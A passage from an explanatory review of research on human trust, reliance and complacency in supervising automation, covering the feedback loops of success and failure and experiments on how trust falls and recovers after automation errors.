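# Feedback loops in trust and reliance on automation

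## Trust, checking and the two feedback loops

Many people supervise automated systems at work, such as an autopilot, an alarm, or a program that diagnoses faults or drafts text. The system does the task while the person watches, ready to step in when it goes wrong. People tend to trust automation more and check it less while it works, and to do the reverse after they see it fail. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, describe these tendencies as two feedback loops, because a person's behaviour affects what they experience next.

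An operator might supervise a spacecraft's life-support system, which automatically keeps oxygen, pressure and carbon dioxide within range. When a part breaks, a red light comes on and an automated aid displays a diagnosis, such as a blocked valve. If the operator confirms the diagnosis, the aid carries out the repair. The operator can first check it against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but each display is hidden until the operator clicks on it, and then stays open for only ten seconds. At the first fault, the operator opens every relevant display, finds that the aid is right and confirms. By the tenth fault the operator opens only one display, and by the twentieth none. When the aid then gives a wrong diagnosis, the operator confirms it without checking, and the fault remains.

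The operator is invented, but the workplace is a real simulator called AutoCAMS. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey used it in *Misuse of automation* (2010), and Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch used it again in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012).

### Trust, reliance and checking

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that automation will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people to rate it. Reliance is a behavior, which here means accepting the aid's diagnosis instead of working one out by hand.

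Trust and reliance often rise and fall together, but not always. Lee and See explain this using a model from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. Other factors can intervene at every step. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. An operator with several other tasks waiting may instead accept an automated aid's diagnosis despite half doubting it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists saving time, reducing workload, avoiding risks and exploring what a system can do as influences on reliance besides trust. Self-confidence also matters, so two operators who trust an aid equally may behave differently because one is surer of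 diagnosing the fault unaided.

Checking, or verification, means looking at independent information to test whether the automation is right. An operator can check an aid and still rely on it. Someone who opens every display before confirming the aid's diagnosis has relied on it just as much as someone who confirms at once without checking anything. A record of accepted diagnoses would look the same for both operators until the aid made a mistake.

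Complacency is checking less than some stated standard of good monitoring requires. Without an explicit standard, calling an operator complacent only expresses disapproval. Reichenbach and colleagues used a strict standard, which required the operator to open every display needed to verify the diagnosis completely. Neville Moray, whose view Lee and See discuss, has argued that checking seldom may be the best policy available if checking takes a lot of time or effort and the system rarely fails. An operator who seldom checks could therefore be complacent by the strict standard but sensible by Moray's, even when the aid fails.

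Automation bias means relying on automated advice instead of finding and weighing information oneself. It can lead to commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice, as the operator did at the end of the example. It can also lead to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the automation did not report it. For instance, nobody looks at the tank when oxygen is leaking because the red light is off.

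Complacency and automation bias overlap, but neither contains the other. Some people make a commission error because they never looked at the raw data, which is also complacency. Others see that the data contradict the aid and follow the aid anyway. Reichenbach and colleagues add that people may also open the right displays without taking in the information. Mouse clicks are therefore an imperfect measure of checking, because they record where someone looked but not what they understood.

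Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's abilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. Accidents can still happen when trust is well calibrated, because someone who correctly believes that an aid is right 98 times in 100 will still encounter the two cases where it is wrong.

### The 2010 model

Before 2010, researchers mostly treated complacency and automation bias as separate problems. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on both and combined them in one model.

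The model begins with the person, the system and the situation, which together determine how strongly someone tends toward complacency with a particular piece of automation. A reliable system and a busy task both encourage complacency. In the studies that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed, it appeared when manual tasks competed with the automated one for the operator's attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. The life-support simulator creates this kind of competition. Participants must record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon that appears about twice a minute, so every display they open takes time from something else.

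This tendency then leads the operator to look at the raw data less often or less carefully. This step unifies the model because reduced attention can produce both an omission error with an alarm and a commission error with a diagnostic aid.

The result of not checking depends on whether the automation is right, and it usually is. The operator has taken a risk, but the repair works, the light turns green, and the operator has saved some effort. This experience strengthens the tendency to check less, which makes the next uneventful shortcut more likely. Reichenbach and colleagues describe this positive feedback loop as self-amplifying, and they point out that the more reliable the aid, the more likely it is that reduced checking will have no bad result. More reliable automation therefore strengthens the loop more.

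The process resembles what the psychologists Dieter Frey and Stefan Schulz-Hardt called learned carelessness in 1997. Lüdtke, Osterloh and colleagues summarise the theory in *Cognitive Modelling of Pilot Errors and Error Recovery in Flight Management Tasks* (2010). When people follow a safety precaution several times and no hazard appears, the precaution looks unnecessary. Dropping it has an immediate advantage, such as saved time, and when still no harm follows, they become more likely to neglect it again. In *Psychological Perspectives on Perceived Safety* (2019), Raue and Schneider put more weight on people's conclusion that all is well and will stay that way.

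If people become careless because they have concluded that the automation is safe, their trust should rise as their checking falls. But if carelessness is a habit reinforced by the effort it saves, checking could fall while trust stays the same.

Lüdtke and colleagues built the habit version into a computer model of a pilot. When the simulated pilot changes the route, air traffic control sends back a final version, and the pilot must check its altitudes before activating it. Normally nothing has changed. After ten repetitions, the program formed a shortcut that skipped the display and assumed "no changes". Later in the simulation, a fuel-pump fault required the aircraft to stay at or below 10,000 feet. Air traffic control sent a route at 11,000 feet, the simulated pilot activated it without looking, and the aircraft began to climb. No human pilot took part, and the number ten reflects the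 program's learning rule. But the program has no variable for trust, and it still dropped the check after repetition because the shortcut took less effort.

The other branch of the 2010 model, the negative feedback loop, begins when the automation fails. If the operator is not paying attention, the failure leads to an error. If the operator finds out, they trust the automation less, become less prone to complacency, and check more.

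Experiencing an automation failure may reduce complacency only about the function that failed. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), trained 24 people on a simulated plant with an aid that both raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Some of them experienced missed alarms during training, while the others were only told that failures might occur. Those who had experienced missed alarms were afterwards less complacent about the alarms and made fewer omission errors, but they were no less complacent about the diagnoses and made no fewer commission errors.

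Parasuraman and Manzey left the relative strength of the two loops, and how they interact, as questions for research.

### What "positive" and "negative" mean

In control theory, "positive" and "negative" describe how a feedback loop affects a change, not whether the result is good. A positive loop is self-reinforcing, meaning that a change produces more change in the same direction, while a negative loop is self-correcting because it counteracts the change.

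A link in a feedback loop is inverse if more of one thing leads to less of the next. A loop is positive if it has an even number of inverse links (including zero) and negative if it has an odd number. The loop driven by success is positive because it has two inverse links: less checking saves more effort, and saved effort without a bad result leads to still less checking. The loop driven by failure is negative because it has three: more trust leads to less checking, less checking lets more failures do damage, and damage that the person notices reduces trust.

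Lüdtke and colleagues call the absence of hazards a "negative reinforcer". In the psychology of learning, negative reinforcement means that a behaviour grows stronger because something unpleasant stops or stays away. The term can be confusing here because negative reinforcement drives the positive loop.

Distrust can also reinforce itself. A person who distrusts a system is unlikely to use it, and so sees little evidence that could change their mind, as Lee and See note in describing their own closed-loop model of trust. Less use leads to less experience of success, which lowers trust further or at least prevents the growth that use would have brought. None of these links is inverse, so in control theory this is a positive loop, even though it holds trust down. From here on, "the positive loop" means the one in which success lowers checking, and "self-reinforcing distrust" means the one that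 runs on disuse.

This form of distrust is a bigger danger when operators can't see how the automation would perform while they aren't relying on it. An operator who ignores a system that highlights possible targets can still see whether the highlights were right, but one who switches a pump to manual control learns nothing about how the automatic controller would have done. If that controller fails, a reasonable drop in trust may therefore lead to permanent disuse, with the operator trusting the controller much less than its reliability warrants.

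### Failures have to be noticed

A failure that nobody notices does not feed the negative loop and may even feed the positive one, because it looks like another success to the person involved. Lee and See similarly suggest that people may monitor highly trusted automation less often, so their trust may keep growing despite occasional faults.

Checking less can make automation seem much more reliable than it is. Suppose that automation fails in a fraction *f* of cases, that a person checks a fraction *c* of cases and catches every failure among them, and that an unchecked failure comes to light by itself with probability *s*. The person then notices failures in a fraction *f* × (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *s*) of cases. If the automation fails once in 100 cases, someone who checks everything notices one failure per 100 cases. Someone who checks a fifth of cases, where a tenth of the unchecked failures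 surface, notices about one per 360, so the same automation seems to fail less than a third as often.

The value of *s* varies greatly between jobs. In the life-support simulator it is close to 1, because the light stays red after a wrong repair. It is probably much lower for a wrong figure in an automated summary that someone files and never opens again. When *s* is low, the positive loop weakens the negative loop by removing the observations that the negative loop depends on.

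### What it would mean for one loop to dominate

"Which loop is stronger?" can mean at least three things, and the answers need not agree.

It can mean the larger effect per event, found by comparing how much one noticed failure changes trust or checking with how much one correct result does. An experimenter can measure this within an hour.

It can also mean the longer-lasting effect. A failure might cause a sharp drop in trust that disappears by the next day, or a small change that is permanent. Trust has inertia, meaning that present trust depends partly on past trust and so changes with a delay. A single rating taken straight after a failure is therefore a poor measure of the lasting effect. How long the effect appears to last also depends on what is measured. Reichenbach and colleagues found that after an early failure, trust ratings slowly recovered while checking stayed high.

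In practice, the most important sense of "stronger" is which loop affects behaviour more over months of use, and this depends on how often events happen as well as on their size. Suppose one noticed failure lowers trust as much as thirty correct results raise it. If the person notices one failure in every 20 cases, the negative loop is stronger and trust falls over time. If they notice one in every 100, the other 99 results more than make up for it and trust rises.

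Over months, people can also stop using the system altogether, which complicates the evidence. Suppose a failure drives away a third of an aid's users and the rest gradually check less. Researchers who studied only the remaining users would find high trust and declining checks, and would miss the people the failure affected most.

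## How far trust falls after one failure, and how it recovers

Researchers have to ask people about their trust repeatedly, before and after a failure, to compare its effect with that of a success. For a long time few did. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) point out in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* that most studies of trust in automation gave only one questionnaire, at the end. A single rating doesn't show whether trust is rising or falling. Most experiments with repeated ratings find that trust falls after a failure people notice, and that it falls further than a single success raises it. Their results differ on how long the fall lasts.

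### The pasteurization plant

Much of this work goes back to a simulated milk plant that John Lee used in four experiments for his doctorate under Neville Moray, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992). The operator tries to pasteurize as much milk as possible by controlling two pumps and a heater, each of which can run automatically or by hand.

Lee and Moray published the first experiment in 1992. As Yang and colleagues describe it, operators completed 10 practice trials and 50 further trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault.

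Lee tested transient faults, which clear up, and continuous faults, which stay, and found that the effects of both on trust were spread over several trials. Lee and Moray described this inertia in a time-series model, in which trust on one trial depends on trust on the previous trial, how much milk the plant produced and whether a pump fault occurred.

Trust could also recover, apparently without a run of flawless performance. Jieun Lee (2020), in the University of Tsukuba thesis *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, cites the 1992 experiment as evidence that trust can recover once operators understand a chronic fault and learn to accommodate it. On this reading, the operators came to trust the faulty pump because they could predict its mistakes.

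In John Lee's second experiment, a model combining trust ratings, self-confidence in manual control and each operator's individual bias explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the automatic controllers. Those figures are high for a psychological model, but they reflect all three factors, not trust alone. The third experiment repeated the result with different faults and showed that the individual biases corresponded to operators' general attitudes towards automation.

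Later researchers often reduce the relationship to a rule: people use the automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves, and take over when it does not. Yang and colleagues attribute this rule partly to Lee and Moray's 1994 paper. Under the rule, a fall in trust changes what operators do only if their trust no longer exceeds their self-confidence. For example, if a fault lowers trust in a pump's automatic control from nine to six, an operator whose self-confidence is five leaves the pump on automatic, while one whose self-confidence is seven switches to manual control.

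John Lee's fourth experiment examined the information that operators used to run the plant. Operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it. The negative loop depends on this link between lower trust and more checking, but most later experiments on trust after failures did not measure it.

### What one failure costs

Lee's operators faced only two pump faults in the first experiment. Yang and colleagues wanted to know whether failures would still affect trust more than successes if people experienced many failures, so they replaced the plant with a quick memory task. They showed 75 adults (average age 23) 150 pictures for two seconds each. The participants then spent four minutes writing about famous people, which made the pictures harder to remember.

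In each of the 40 trials that followed, participants said which of two pictures they had seen before. They chose once alone, saw which picture an automated aid recommended, and chose again. After learning whether their final answer was right, they rated their trust in the aid by marking a line, which the researchers scored from 0 to 100. The aid was right in 70%, 80% or 90% of trials, depending on the group, so the 70% group saw it fail 12 times in about ten minutes.

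A wrong recommendation lowered trust by roughly four to five points on average, and a correct one raised it by one to two. The fairest comparisons hold the person's own performance constant. Among people who chose correctly both times, a wrong recommendation lowered trust by 3.7 points and a correct one raised it by 1.2. Among people who chose wrongly both times, the figures were 4.2 and 1.6. One failure therefore undid about three successes, though the ratio varied with the outcome of the trial. There was no sign that these changes depended on the aid's overall reliability, or that people with the worst aid became hardened to its failures.

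If one failure cancels three successes, trust should hold roughly steady with an aid that is right three times in four, fall with a worse aid and rise with a better one. The final ratings fit this reasonably well, averaging 57 in the group with the 70% aid, 74 with the 80% aid and 82 with the 90% aid. With an aid that was right 99 times in 100, the successes would have about thirty times the total effect of the single failure. That extrapolation is crude, since trust already near the top of the scale has little room to rise, but it shows how successes can have the larger total effect even when a single failure affects trust more than a single success.

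*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports, from exploratory analyses, that when people could see how predictions turned out, their trust in an AI system generally grew over time because it was usually accurate. But their trust dropped in the tasks that followed a case in which they had trusted the AI and its prediction had been worse than their own.

### Recovery within a single drive

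Trust fell by only five points in a hundred over a forgotten picture, so there was little to recover. Researchers at Ulm University in Germany staged something more alarming. They put 31 people in a driving simulator for a 23-mile trip in a car that steered, kept its speed and overtook by itself. Participants could play Tetris on a tablet during the drive. The researchers paused the simulation after each of seven overtaking manoeuvres and asked participants to rate their trust on a seven-point scale.

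For 16 of the drivers, the car broke down about halfway. It gave a warning, switched on the right indicator, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. The driver then drove by hand briefly before handing control back to the car. Average trust in this group was 5.7 before the breakdown, 5.1 just after it and 5.7 again after one more manoeuvre. By the seventh manoeuvre it had reached 6.0, compared with 5.7 among drivers whose car never broke down.

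In the second experiment, trust fell and recovered in the same way among 11 drivers who had received little explanation of possible malfunctions, going from 5.6 to 5.1 and back to 5.6. Another 12 drivers had learned beforehand why the car might malfunction and had experienced a breakdown during practice. Their trust did not drop significantly.

Finding no lasting difference between groups of a dozen people is weak evidence that there was none. Near the end of the session in the first experiment, the car asked all the drivers to take over for a second time, as it was designed to do when it reached its limits. Trust fell in both groups and had not recovered by the last rating. The drivers seem to have forgiven a breakdown more readily than a repeated request to take over, though the session ended too soon to show whether trust would have recovered after the second request too.

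Jieun Lee tested 56 drivers aged 19 to 75 in four simulated drives. On the third, the automation disconnected on a bend after five seconds' notice, because of either sudden fog or a malfunction. Average trust fell by between one and six points on a 100-point scale, depending on the group. After the fourth drive, in which nothing went wrong, it rose by an average of six points. Trust recovered after both the fog and the malfunction, although Lee had predicted that it would recover only after the fog. The overall fall was too small to distinguish from chance, but the rise was statistically significant. Trust fell and then rose in 32 of the 56 drivers.

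### Trust that stays down

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, used a betting game to study how users' trust changes when an AI gives wrong answers with high confidence. Players saw 60 questions built on fictional premises, so general knowledge didn't help. Each question came with a simulated AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. Players judged whether the answer was correct, bet up to ten cents on their judgment, and then learned whether they were right.

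Even in ordinary play, about 30% of the answers were wrong, but these usually came with lower confidence scores than the right ones, so players could learn to spot them. After ten ordinary questions, one group saw five wrong answers in a row with high confidence scores, then 45 more ordinary questions. This group bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in a group that saw only ordinary questions. It also judged fewer answers correctly, 78% compared with 89%.

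Dhuliawala and colleagues varied the number of confident errors. A single error lowered later bets by half a cent, a drop they could not distinguish from no effect. Three errors lowered bets by 0.8 cents and five by 1.4. Seven or nine errors did not lower bets any further, although players' total earnings kept falling.

The bets barely recovered. In the group with five errors, players bet an average of 5.4 cents up to the fortieth question and 5.3 cents after it. But they largely relearned how to read the AI's confidence scores. Their judgements went from 86% correct to 90%, close to the 92% of players who had seen no confident errors.

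Low bets in this game show that players doubted their ability to tell good answers from bad ones. They don't directly measure distrust of the AI, because a player who is certain that an answer is wrong can bet the full ten cents against it. This self-doubt may be the more lasting harm. Players needed one cue for every later decision, the AI's confidence, and the confident errors had made it unreliable.

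When the confident errors were all in mathematics, for example, players also bet less on trivia. Their bets on the unaffected subject fell a little over half as much as their bets on the affected one. By contrast, Bahner and colleagues had found that missed alarms did not make people less complacent about the same aid's diagnoses. A loss of trust may spread from one function to another more easily than an increase in checking does, but the tasks differ too much to tell.

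Trust can fall a long way when failures repeat. In *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, a driving study from the University of California, Los Angeles, Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 50 people who each took four short drives in a simulated automated car. In every drive, the car began to follow the vehicle ahead too closely, sometimes with a warning to brake and sometimes without. The share of participants who agreed that they would feel safe in an automated vehicle fell from 74% before the drives to 28% afterwards, and the share who agreed that automation offered more safety than manual driving fell from 58% to 24%.

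The questions were about automated vehicles in general, so people had drawn conclusions about a whole technology from the failures of one simulated car. The final survey came straight after the four failures, with no error-free drives in which trust could have recovered, so the result indicates how far trust fell but not how long the drop lasted. There was also no comparison group whose car drove properly throughout.

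Low trust can outlast the unreliability that caused it. In an experiment at Dalhousie University in Canada, 98 people judged over 300 trials whether an image contained more blue or more orange squares, with advice from an automated aid. The split was 51 to 49, and the image disappeared after 1.2 seconds. For 53 people, the aid began at 50% reliability, no better than chance, and improved by ten percentage points every 50 trials until it was perfect. Their trust declined over the experiment and did not recover even in the last 50 trials, when the aid made no mistakes.

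Nobody told these participants whether their answers were right, so they had little chance to see the improvement. When the laboratory gave another 49 people an aid that started at 70% reliability, trust rose for four blocks of 50 trials and then levelled off. But in the first block they trusted their aid less than the earlier group had trusted the 50% aid, which suggests that without feedback neither group could judge reliability very well. The rise in trust therefore may not show that a decent start makes recovery possible.

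*The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (Holland and Neyedli, 2025) suggests that missing feedback is not the whole explanation. In the study, 80 people saw the true answer after every trial, while the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Trust hardly changed in either group, and people who started with the perfect aid trusted it more throughout. First impressions apparently set the level of trust in both groups.

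A version of the experiment by Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, complicates that conclusion. Their 80 participants answered before seeing the advice and could then change their answer. Trust stayed level in both groups and did not differ between them. Across three experiments with nearly the same task, trust has fallen in one, stayed level but differed between groups in another, and stayed level and similar between groups in this one. These mixed results are a weak basis for a general law of first impressions. In all three, though, trust did not rise among people whose aid improved from 50% to 100%.

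In the 2024 experiment, people's reliance on the aid tended to change with its reliability, while their trust ratings stayed the same. Holland and colleagues counted how often people switched to the aid's answer when it contradicted their own. Switching tended to increase as the aid improved and decrease as it got worse. The changes were small, around two or three percentage points per block, and only the contrast between the groups was statistically reliable. Someone who reports no recovery of trust may therefore already be relying on the system more.

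### Failures that hardly register

The Tsukuba thesis contains the clearest challenge to the view that failures greatly damage trust. Besides running the driving experiment, Jieun Lee rebuilt the pasteurization plant to repeat a 1996 study by Muir and Moray. In the original study, six engineering students trusted the pumps less when the pumps responded inaccurately and when the display showed the wrong flow.

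In the first replication, 12 students operated nine versions of the plant. The pump delivered the requested flow, 10% more than requested, or an amount that varied randomly around the request. The display was accurate or wrong in similar ways. Three students let the plant crash, and Lee excluded their data. Among the other nine, pump errors had no detectable effect on overall trust. Random display errors did lower trust, to an average of 75 out of 100, compared with 83 for an accurate display. A further experiment with engineering students again found an effect from the display but not from the pump. Lee concludes that failures can have relatively small effects on trust in process-control tasks.

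Most of the operators were unaware of the errors while running the plant. The errors also did little harm, because in every version of the first replication the operators pasteurized at least 88% of the milk on average. Nine people are also too few to reveal anything but large effects. Lee suggests that people today may differ from those of the 1980s because they have grown used to automation. The students in the first replication left the pump on automatic for 64% of the time, compared with 12% in the original study. But in the later experiment with engineering students the figure was only 27%, so the change of era cannot be the only explanation.

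These findings are compatible with the sharp drops in trust that John Lee and Moray saw after distinct faults, because a pump that is always slightly off has no distinct moment of failure for the operator to notice. The replications indicate how visible a failure must be, and perhaps how serious its consequences must be, before the negative loop begins.

### Why some people recover and others do not

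The experiments differ in so many ways at once that comparing them cannot isolate a cause. It can rule out some easy explanations.

| Experiment | What went wrong | Fall in trust | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Wrong advice in 10–30% of trials | 4–5 points in 100 per failure | About three correct recommendations |
| Ulm simulator, first experiment | One announced breakdown | 0.6 on a seven-point scale | By the next rating |
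| Jieun Lee, driving experiment | One disconnection on a bend | 1–6 points in 100 | After the next drive |
| Dhuliawala and colleagues | Five confident errors in a row | 1.4 cents on a ten-cent bet | None visible over 45 questions |
| Dalhousie, aid starting at 50% | About half the advice in the first 50 trials | Gradual decline | None by trial 300 |
| Correa-Jullian and colleagues | Four failures in four drives | 74% to 28% feeling safe | Not measured |

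Differences in length explain less than they seem to. Trust recovered after one manoeuvre in the driving experiment but had not recovered after 45 questions in the betting game. However, the average player finished the game in 6.7 minutes, so those 45 questions took about five minutes. The 23-mile drive included seven manoeuvres, which leaves a few minutes for each. The "fast" recovery and the "very slow" one may therefore have had similar amounts of time. These experiments don't show whether trust recovers with each good experience or just with time.

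Initial trust seems to matter, though a good start doesn't guarantee recovery. The Ulm drivers had watched several smooth manoeuvres before the breakdown, while the Dalhousie participants who never regained trust had started with a useless aid. But the players in the betting game had ten questions before the errors began, and their bets still stayed low afterwards.

A better explanation may be what people learn about the system from a failure. When a car announces a fault and parks itself safely, it has still handled the fault well, and the driver can reasonably treat the episode as an exception. When a system makes five errors in a row with high confidence, a player has reason to doubt every later confidence score. After fifty trials of advice no better than a coin toss, people can reasonably conclude that the aid is worthless, and they then have little reason to keep testing it.

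Whether people keep using the system also matters. The Ulm and Tsukuba drivers could take over whenever they liked, but the experiments encouraged them to let the car drive. After the failure they therefore saw it succeed repeatedly, and distrust had no opportunity to reinforce itself. Distrust had more opportunity to do so in the pasteurization plant, where operators could switch a pump to manual and leave it there. The Dalhousie participants fall in between. The aid's advice appeared on every trial, and in the first experiment their answers became more accurate as the aid improved, so they cannot have ignored it completely. They apparently benefited from the aid without coming to trust it.

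### The limits of laboratory ratings

Asking people to rate their trust prompts them to think about it. At Ulm, the simulation stopped for every questionnaire, which gave drivers time to review the car's record that they would not have on a real motorway. Frequent questions might make people notice failures they would otherwise have dismissed, or notice the successes that followed, so the direction of the bias is unknown. Yang and colleagues add that a single question may miss some aspects of trust, though asking more than one is impractical when people must answer 40 times in a row.

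The stakes were also low. Yang's participants could earn a bonus of one to five dollars, players of the betting game won or lost cents, and simulator crashes injured no one. Dhuliawala and colleagues note that their game's penalties and rewards were equal, whereas missing a tumour does far more harm than an unnecessary second look. They also suspect that trust and mistrust would both be milder in everyday life, where people use a system in bursts and their feelings can fade in between. The experimenters paid people to finish the session, but outside the laboratory, someone who loses confidence in a system may close it and never give another rating.

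Failures were also far more common in these experiments than in most systems that people supervise for a living. The first pasteurization experiment had among the fewest, with two pump faults in 50 trials. Some AI tools may well fail that often, but an autopilot does not. None of these experiments tested operators whose automation fails only once in several thousand uses. Those operators encounter a failure after months of success, when their trust is near its highest and they may have long been out of the habit of checking.

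## Which failures cost the most trust

An operator would probably lose less trust in a life-support aid that misdiagnoses a slow, ambiguous leak than in one that reports a blocked valve when the tank is plainly empty, though each has made one wrong diagnosis. Researchers have studied such differences by varying the difficulty of the task, the harm done, and the timing and form of the error. Some seemingly obvious differences have proved hard to detect, and others depend on when researchers asked participants about their trust.

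### Errors on easy tasks

People tend to judge a machine by their own sense of what is hard. Papenmeier and colleagues found in 2022 that people thought a predictive model was less accurate when it failed on tasks labelled "easy" than on tasks labelled "difficult" or "impossible", and Raux and Dreyfuss reported a similar effect in 2025. Both results concern beliefs, but Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether task difficulty also changes what people do, in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*.

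In one experiment, 577 American adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. The tool failed once, three times or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where a success paid 50 cents. People who had seen one error bid 27 cents on average, those who had seen three bid 24, and those who had seen five bid 21. The difficulty of the failed diagrams made far less difference. Bids averaged 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 when they were on hard ones, a gap that could easily be chance.

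The researchers measured people's general expectations of AI by questionnaire before and after, and these did fall slightly more after easy errors than after hard ones. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI also bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones. Perhaps the others already knew that AI can fail at simple things. The average bid may also hide a difference, because it covers eight new diagrams of mixed difficulty. A participant who had learned that the tool fails on simple diagrams could bid less for those and more for the complex ones, leaving the average unchanged.

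Participants in the experiment saw a summary of how often the tool had failed, so they knew about its errors on hard tasks as well as easy ones. At work, people have to spot errors themselves, and they do that best on tasks they could have done alone. Errors on easy tasks may therefore feed the negative loop more often because people notice them, an effect the summary would have removed.

### Harm, and what the person could have done alone

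Outcome bias is the tendency to judge the same decision more harshly when it ends badly. Yang and colleagues could test for it in their picture-memory task because participants were free to ignore the aid's wrong advice. The same error by the aid lowered trust by 3.7 points when participants stuck with their own correct choice and by 5.0 points when they switched to the aid's wrong one.

Participants chose whether to switch, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of switching. They may have switched when they trusted the aid more, and so had more trust to lose. Still, the result suggests that a failure reduces trust less when the operator is checking the aid. An operator who checks a wrong diagnosis and rejects it avoids the harm and partly forgives the error. An operator who has stopped checking notices fewer failures but probably loses more trust over each one.

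Yang and colleagues also looked for a contrast effect, in which people judge the aid against their own performance. A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.9 points when it led someone to change a wrong first choice, but by only 1.2 when it confirmed a right one. After failures, trust fell slightly more when people had switched from a right choice to a wrong one on the aid's advice than when they had been wrong from the start, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

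If the effect is real, experts should gain less trust in an aid than novices do from the same performance record. An expert who is usually right without the aid mostly gets confirmations, which add little trust, and has more reason to resent the aid's errors. Yang and colleagues did not test experts, and their participants differed only in how well they remembered pictures.

### Severe errors, early and late

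The worst possible outcome in the memory task was a wrong answer. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, asked 364 people to imagine higher stakes, as either military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children from harmful images on social media. Each participant watched a classifier label 14 images. For most participants, the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless image as dangerous, at the start, at the end or somewhere in between. Another 117 people had rated beforehand how severe each possible error was.

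Participants rated their trust once, after the last image, on a five-point scale. Trust averaged 3.03 in the severe conditions and 3.27 in the mild ones. The combination of severity and timing mattered more. Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild error came last. One participant wrote that the device had made only one mistake, "but it was a really big one." The low ratings after a late, severe error were statistically significant only in the military role, so people may need to believe that lives are at stake before severity affects their trust much.

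Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), in *The Trust Recovery Journey*, seem to have reached the opposite conclusion about timing. Their 208 participants judged 14 legal cases before and after receiving an AI's advice. Trust fell after both early and late errors and recovered quickly, but reliance on the advice dropped significantly only after early ones. Kim, Yang and Zhang (2023), in *When Algorithms Err*, likewise found that an early error caused a large and persistent drop in reliance, while a late one had a smaller, temporary effect. Timing made no difference when people had more control over how to use the algorithm's predictions.

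Most of the disagreement comes from when the researchers measured. Freel and colleagues asked for a rating just after the late error, when participants who saw it had had no chance to recover, whereas those who saw the early error had since watched 13 correct classifications. Kahr and colleagues kept following people after the error, so they could see how much their behaviour changed and whether it changed back. A 2025 student project at the Berlin University Alliance fits both accounts. People rated an AI as more trustworthy after an early error than after a late one, but followed its advice about as much in both cases.

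If every success added a fixed amount to trust and every error subtracted a fixed amount, one error among 14 images would leave the same final rating wherever it fell. A late error leaves a lower rating, so either people give recent events more weight or trust has a ceiling. Suppose trust starts at 70 and cannot rise above 80, each success adds 2, and each error subtracts 6. If the error comes last, trust reaches 80 after five successes, stays there, and ends at 74. If the error comes first, trust drops to 64 and then climbs to 80.

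Early errors are therefore more likely to cause disuse than late ones, because people have little experience of success to weigh against them and have not yet become tolerant. Kahr's doctoral thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), reports that familiarity with a system made people more forgiving of its errors, and adds that this "may not always be appropriate." If so, a long run of success weakens the negative loop in two ways, because people notice fewer failures and react less to the ones they notice.

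### Clumsy failures and smooth ones

Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, used the psychologist James Reason's classification of human error. In a slip, the plan is right but the execution fails; in a lapse, the plan is lost partway through; and in a mistake, the plan is wrong. They made videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic water bottle in the trash. In the slip, its gripper stayed closed and pushed the bottle along the table. In the lapse, it reached for the bottle and froze for 15 seconds. In the three mistakes, it smoothly threw away a reusable thermos, threw away a stapler, or put a marker in a mug.

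The 326 participants bet two dollars on either the robot's next attempt or a coin flip, and said how confident they were. Violette and colleagues combined the bet and the confidence into a score from −5 to +5. The slip lowered the score by 3.4 points, the lapse by 2.5, the marker by 1.7 and the stapler by 0.7, while the thermos didn't lower it. This ranking is tentative because only about 30 people saw each video, and the overall difference between failures narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance after the researchers corrected for running several tests.

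This partly reflects what people noticed. Of those who saw the robot throw away the thermos, 42% thought it had done its job, although the bottle was still on the table. Others gave the robot credit for skill. One participant who had watched it throw away the stapler believed in its abilities but was less sure that it would pick up the right thing next time. People may trust a machine more after it smoothly does the wrong thing than after it fumbles the right one, even when the wrong action does more harm.

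### False alarms and misses

An alarm can fail by sounding when nothing is wrong (a false alarm) or by staying silent when something is (a miss). People respond less to alarms after false alarms, whereas after misses they stop taking silence as a sign that all is well and check for themselves.

Two hypothetical leak alarms each make 1,000 inspections, 50 of which involve a real leak. Each is wrong 40 times, so both are 96% accurate.

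| | Alarm prone to false alarms | Alarm prone to misses |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks it reports | 48 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| Leaks it misses | 2 | 38 |
| False alarms | 38 | 2 |
| Chance that an alarm is real | 56% | 86% |
| Chance that silence hides a leak | 0.2% | 3.9% |

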